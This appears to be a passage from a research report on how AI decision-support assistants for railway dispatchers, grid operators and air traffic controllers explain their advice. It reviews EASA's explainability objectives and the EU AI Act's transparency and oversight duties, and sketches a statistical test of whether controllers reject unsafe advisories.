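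The main obstacle in practice has been the interface. Recommendations appear in a separate window, so the dispatcher has to read each one, find the trains it concerns in the main control system, judge the advice and telephone the signaller who will carry it out. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers therefore leave some recommendations unused, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts, when the assistant is supposed to help most. A better explanation in the same window would only give the dispatcher more to read.

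In the planned design, a warning symbol marks the conflict in the main system. The dispatcher clicks it to see the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. An accepted recommendation goes to the signaller, who can also accept or reject it. The two need to talk only if they disagree. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that the company planned to integrate the recommendations by December 2026 and expects the full system by the end of 2027.

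Zieger and Richta mention positive and critical feedback but give no acceptance rates and don't compare dispatchers with and without the assistant. Other railway work is mostly guidance or preliminary research. *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws seven principles from 187 papers and interviews with experts, and Utrecht University's *Understanding decision-making and human-AI collaboration by railway planners* describes a project on how planners work with AI. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, observe that interaction design lags behind the algorithms. No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help railway dispatchers tell good AI advice from bad.

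### Comparison with air traffic control

Air traffic control has much stronger evidence about explanations:

| | Air traffic control | Power grids | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test of advice with professionals | 34 controllers, with three sources of advice and three displays | Eight operators, with one tool and no comparison | No controlled test found |
| Planned tests with wrong advice or a faulty agent | Yes, mostly with students | None found | None found |
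| Where operators used the assistant | Simulators | A working control room and a laboratory | Working control rooms |

One advantage of the grid and railway studies is that they include assistants in real control rooms. ADA-PMB's dispatchers had to telephone a colleague before acting on the assistant's advice, and this turned out to matter a great deal. MAHALO could compare three displays under controlled conditions, but its controllers didn't have to make such a call. A simulator test that leaves out such steps may overestimate how often operators will use an assistant.

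The results of the air traffic experiments may not carry over to grid and railway control either. MAHALO's controllers judged simple conflicts that they could solve themselves. TenneT's operators have an evening to compare strategies they might never have thought of, so a detailed explanation could well be more useful to them.

TenneT could test this without a live simulator, because GridOptions works with forecasts. Researchers could take past days, add a wrong breaker position or line rating to some of them, and ask operators to choose a strategy with and without an explanation. Even if the tool's eight users each judged ten faulty strategies and together caught all 80, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence and treating the trials as independent. Several grid companies would have to pool their operators to get a more precise estimate.

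## Showing a regulator that operators can understand the system

A company that has tested its assistant with operators may also have to convince a regulator that those operators can understand it. The requirements depend on the industry. The aviation regulator EASA has published detailed objectives for explanations to controllers and pilots, but they aren't binding yet. The EU's AI Act, a general law that covers some grid assistants, is binding but much less specific.

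### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's fullest published guidance is the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). In it, EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work and authority with the "end user", who in air traffic control is usually the controller. The levels are coarser than the research scales of automation, and the need for explanations changes with them:

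| Level | What the system does | What explanations are for |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Improves information the operator already uses | Nothing new compared with existing systems |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision, for example by suggesting a route | Helping the operator decide |
| 2A, cooperation | Does its share of a fixed division of work | Following what the system decides and does |
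| 2B, collaboration | Shares ideas and adjusts the division of work with the operator | Negotiating towards a common goal |
| 3A, more autonomous | Acts independently, but the operator can override it | Knowing when to override |
| 3B, fully autonomous | Acts with no end user | No operational explanation |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes Level 2 systems as deciding or acting automatically under human oversight. By that description, an agent that proposes a heading and waits for approval is Level 1B, while one that turns the aircraft unless the controller vetoes it is Level 2. But the concept paper gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A without saying who approves the action. A company building such a tool should settle the level with EASA early, because Level 2 adds objectives for teamwork between people and AI.

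### What an explanation has to achieve

EASA defines operational explainability as giving end users understandable information on how the system reached its results. Since nobody can measure that directly, the concept paper splits it into attributes and sets objectives for each:

- The applicant works out which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10) and presents explanations clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11).
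- Operators can use the explanation to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12, relevance).
- The level of detail suits the task, the situation, and the operator's expertise and trust (EXP-13). If the display is adjustable, operators can change the level themselves (EXP-14).
- The explanation comes at a suitable time (EXP-15), with more available on request (EXP-16).
- The explanation is valid (EXP-17).
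- Operators learn what to do when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for or loses confidence (EXP-18), and they get timely warning of unsafe conditions (EXP-19).

For relevance, EASA suggests that an explanation could include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. An applicant who put all of this on a radar screen would probably fail the objective on detail, because EASA also warns that long explanations take effort to process and lose their value in a time-critical situation.

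EASA expects operators who have little trust in a system to want more detail, but most of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed did not want more.

The guidance on timing leaves a loophole. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical, and it counts what operators learned in training as "latent explainability". A company could therefore show a controller only a heading during a five-minute conflict and explain it afterwards. The controller would then have little basis for assessing the heading, which the relevance objective is meant to provide. Displaying the predicted separation beside the heading would come closer to satisfying both the timing guidance and the relevance objective.

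The paper discusses validity in one sentence and suggests no method, so the applicant has to find its own, such as the faithfulness tests described earlier.

Air traffic control also lacks a rule that EASA could attach these objectives to. Certification specifications for large aeroplanes cover human factors in flight deck design, but the regulation on air traffic management (2017/373) has no equivalent for controllers' equipment. It does require a safety assessment of changes, which must include the people involved. In the meantime, EASA refers applicants to existing assessment methods from Eurocontrol and the European research programme SESAR.

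### The status of each text

EASA develops rules through notices of proposed amendment (NPAs), which are drafts for public comment. Its work on AI now consists of three published texts and one that was still missing in September 2026:

| Text | Published | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Draft, comments closed on 10 March 2026 |
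| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft guidance, comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Applies the specifications to individual areas of aviation | Still to come on 10 September 2026 |

The terms of reference for the rules, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and list the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing among those to be amended. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA calls explainability a key element of the first proposal, intended to help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The proposal also bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation and initially limits how critical their functions may be.

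Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the second proposal would follow in 2026. It was missing from EASA's official list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, at the end of May and from the agency's consultation list in late July. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) still described it as a future step in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* and said the first proposal was awaiting EASA's responses to comments. Corry (2026) reported in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* that people at a November event still described certification as a critical hurdle and the industry standard ED-324 as emerging.

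Developers of reinforcement learning agents have the least regulatory guidance. EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Proposed Issue 03 does address reinforcement learning, but EASA (2026) describes that issue as exploratory and asks for comments. A company can use the draft to plan its evidence, but it can't yet know which requirements its agent will have to meet.

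### Which grid assistants the AI Act covers

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III includes safety components used in managing the supply of electricity, but doesn't list rail or air traffic. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

An agent that switches lines by itself to prevent overloads very probably qualifies, because a wrong action could start a blackout. It is less clear whether the definition covers a tool that searches for cheaper next-day plans if separate software and a dispatcher both check those plans. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work, but a developer who relies on the exemption has to document why it applies.

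Much therefore depends on how "safety component" is defined. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warn that a narrower definition could take critical systems out of the high-risk category. Their example is AI-supported braking, but a grid assistant could lose its high-risk classification in the same way.

### Transparency and human oversight under the Act

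Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a grid company. The developer has to provide instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and the foreseeable conditions that could create a risk. A company could receive these instructions without its dispatchers ever reading them.

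Article 14 is closer to the control room. The design must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because a dispatcher who can define the term could still accept a wrong switching action. To show effective oversight, a developer would do better to measure how often dispatchers reject wrong advice.

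Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For grid systems, the developer assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check the system before it goes into service. The evidence therefore goes into a file that an authority may ask to see, possibly after something has gone wrong.

The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but that right doesn't cover critical infrastructure. A household that loses power can't use it to find out why an agent opened a breaker.

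### Railways, aviation and the new dates

The Act affects railways and aviation mainly through their own safety laws. A railway AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of equipment that needs independent certification under EU rail law. An assistant that only reorders trains, while the signalling prevents collisions, probably isn't a safety component. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly even to high-risk railway systems, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new railway rules.

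Article 108 creates a similar arrangement for aviation, including air traffic management. EASA describes its first proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links the agency's ethics objectives to four of the Act's articles, including 13 and 14.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates affect the three industries differently:

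| System | How the Act applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grid assistant that is a safety component | Directly, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Railway safety component that needs independent certification | Through future railway rules | Counts as high-risk from 2 August 2028, with duties once the railway rules apply |
| Air traffic agent | Through aviation rules | Not set, depends on EASA's rulemaking |

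A grid assistant already in service when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. For example, if GridOptions counts as high-risk, a major redesign could bring it under the Act.

Relying on sector rules for the details can also create a gap. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the directly applicable regime, and Ståhl and Romani point out that the Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into machinery law. In their view, technical standards can't replace the missing law in the meantime. Air traffic control is in a similar position until EASA finishes its rules.

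### Requirements outside the EU

Other aviation authorities are working from similar ideas. The CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework, but it covers aircraft, not control rooms. The US Federal Aviation Administration was in the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan with guiding principles, so an applicant can't demonstrate compliance with it.

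In its September 2026 paper, EASA offers its approach to authorities in Asia and the Pacific as a reference, not as a model to copy unchanged. It suggests asking applicants how they have dealt with alerts, explanations, overrides and training, and whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An authority could put the same questions to a grid company or a railway.

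### Turning one objective into evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from the British research partnership Project Bluebird, makes explainability the goal of such an argument. The relevance objective, EXP-12, suits an assurance case because it specifies something the operator must be able to do.

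Suppose a company has an agent that proposes headings to en-route controllers and shows the predicted separation beside each one. It claims that controllers can use this figure to reject headings that would cause a loss of separation, before it is too late to act. EASA sets no pass marks, so the ones here are invented:

| What has to be true | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted separation is correct (EXP-17) | 10,000 fast simulations, some with false positions or unexpected wind | The figure is over half a mile too high, with no warning, in more than 1% of cases |
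| Controllers reject unsafe headings (EXP-12) | 46 unsafe advisories among many sound ones, in busy simulated traffic | Controllers accept two or more |
| The explanation makes a difference (EXP-12) | The same test with a second group that sees only the heading | The second group does about as well |
| Controllers decide in time (EXP-15) | Decision times from the same simulation | Any late response to an unsafe advisory counts as accepting it |
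| Controllers still use sound advice | Sound advisories from the same simulation | They reject over five percentage points more of it than the second group |

If the true miss rate were 10%, controllers would accept at most one of the 46 unsafe advisories with a probability of

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

A pass therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, assuming the trials are independent. Giving each of 46 controllers one unsafe advisory would come closest to independence.

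The comparison with the second group is harder to pass. If the group with the explanation misses one unsafe heading, the other group has to miss at least eight of its 46 for the difference to be statistically significant. If both groups catch nearly every unsafe heading, the controllers may be safe, but the company hasn't shown that they use the explanation to judge the advice.

A 10% miss rate may also be too high. If the agent proposes an unsafe heading once in 10,000 advisories and controllers miss one in ten of these, they will accept one unsafe heading per 100,000 advisories. At 500 advisories a day, that is one every 200 days, before counting later safeguards such as conflict alerts. The regulator may want a better agent, a better explanation or a stricter test.

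The multiplication works only if controllers catch the agent's real errors as reliably as they caught the errors in the test. A false aircraft position could corrupt both the heading and the predicted separation, and controllers might then miss nearly every error. The company should report the results for such faults separately, because a good average could hide poor results on them.

### Whether regulators can test explanations

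An applicant could satisfy several of EASA's objectives, as written, with documents alone. Under EXP-10, the applicant should "characterise" the need for explanations, and under EXP-12, EXP-13 and EXP-15 it should "define" their relevance, level of detail and timing. The suggested means of compliance for relevance lists possible content but includes no method for testing whether operators can use it. Werner (2026) similarly points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes to use for other parts of the framework.

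There is a case for this flexibility, because no single pass mark would suit both a controller with five minutes and a flow manager with several hours. A regulator could let applicants set their own pass mark but require them to state and justify it before the test, so that they can't choose one that fits the results.

Explanations that state facts about the traffic are the easiest to verify. For example, a predicted separation can be compared with the real distance. The statement "I turned this aircraft because it was slower" describes the agent's reasoning, so it needs a faithfulness test. Applicants will probably prefer explanations about the traffic, although these reveal little about the agent's weaknesses.

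In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, that could exclude most neural networks. EASA's operational objectives, however, would allow a neural network if the operator gets usable information and the developer meets separate requirements on training data, testing and monitoring.

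A company could also meet the objectives with a display that nobody uses. A "Why?" button that gives details on request would meet EXP-16 even if no controller ever pressed it. Experienced controllers might well ignore such a button, since longer explanations had no measurable benefit for them in several trials.

Another objective, EXP-09, requires records of how the system and its users interact, which could include how often operators open an explanation. A low number is ambiguous, because operators may already see enough on the main display or may have stopped checking the advice. Regular simulator sessions that include some wrong advice would help distinguish these cases. If operators reject the wrong advice without opening the explanation, the company can consider removing the explanation. If they accept the wrong advice, the argument the company used to get approval no longer holds,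 even if the explanation did well in the original test.
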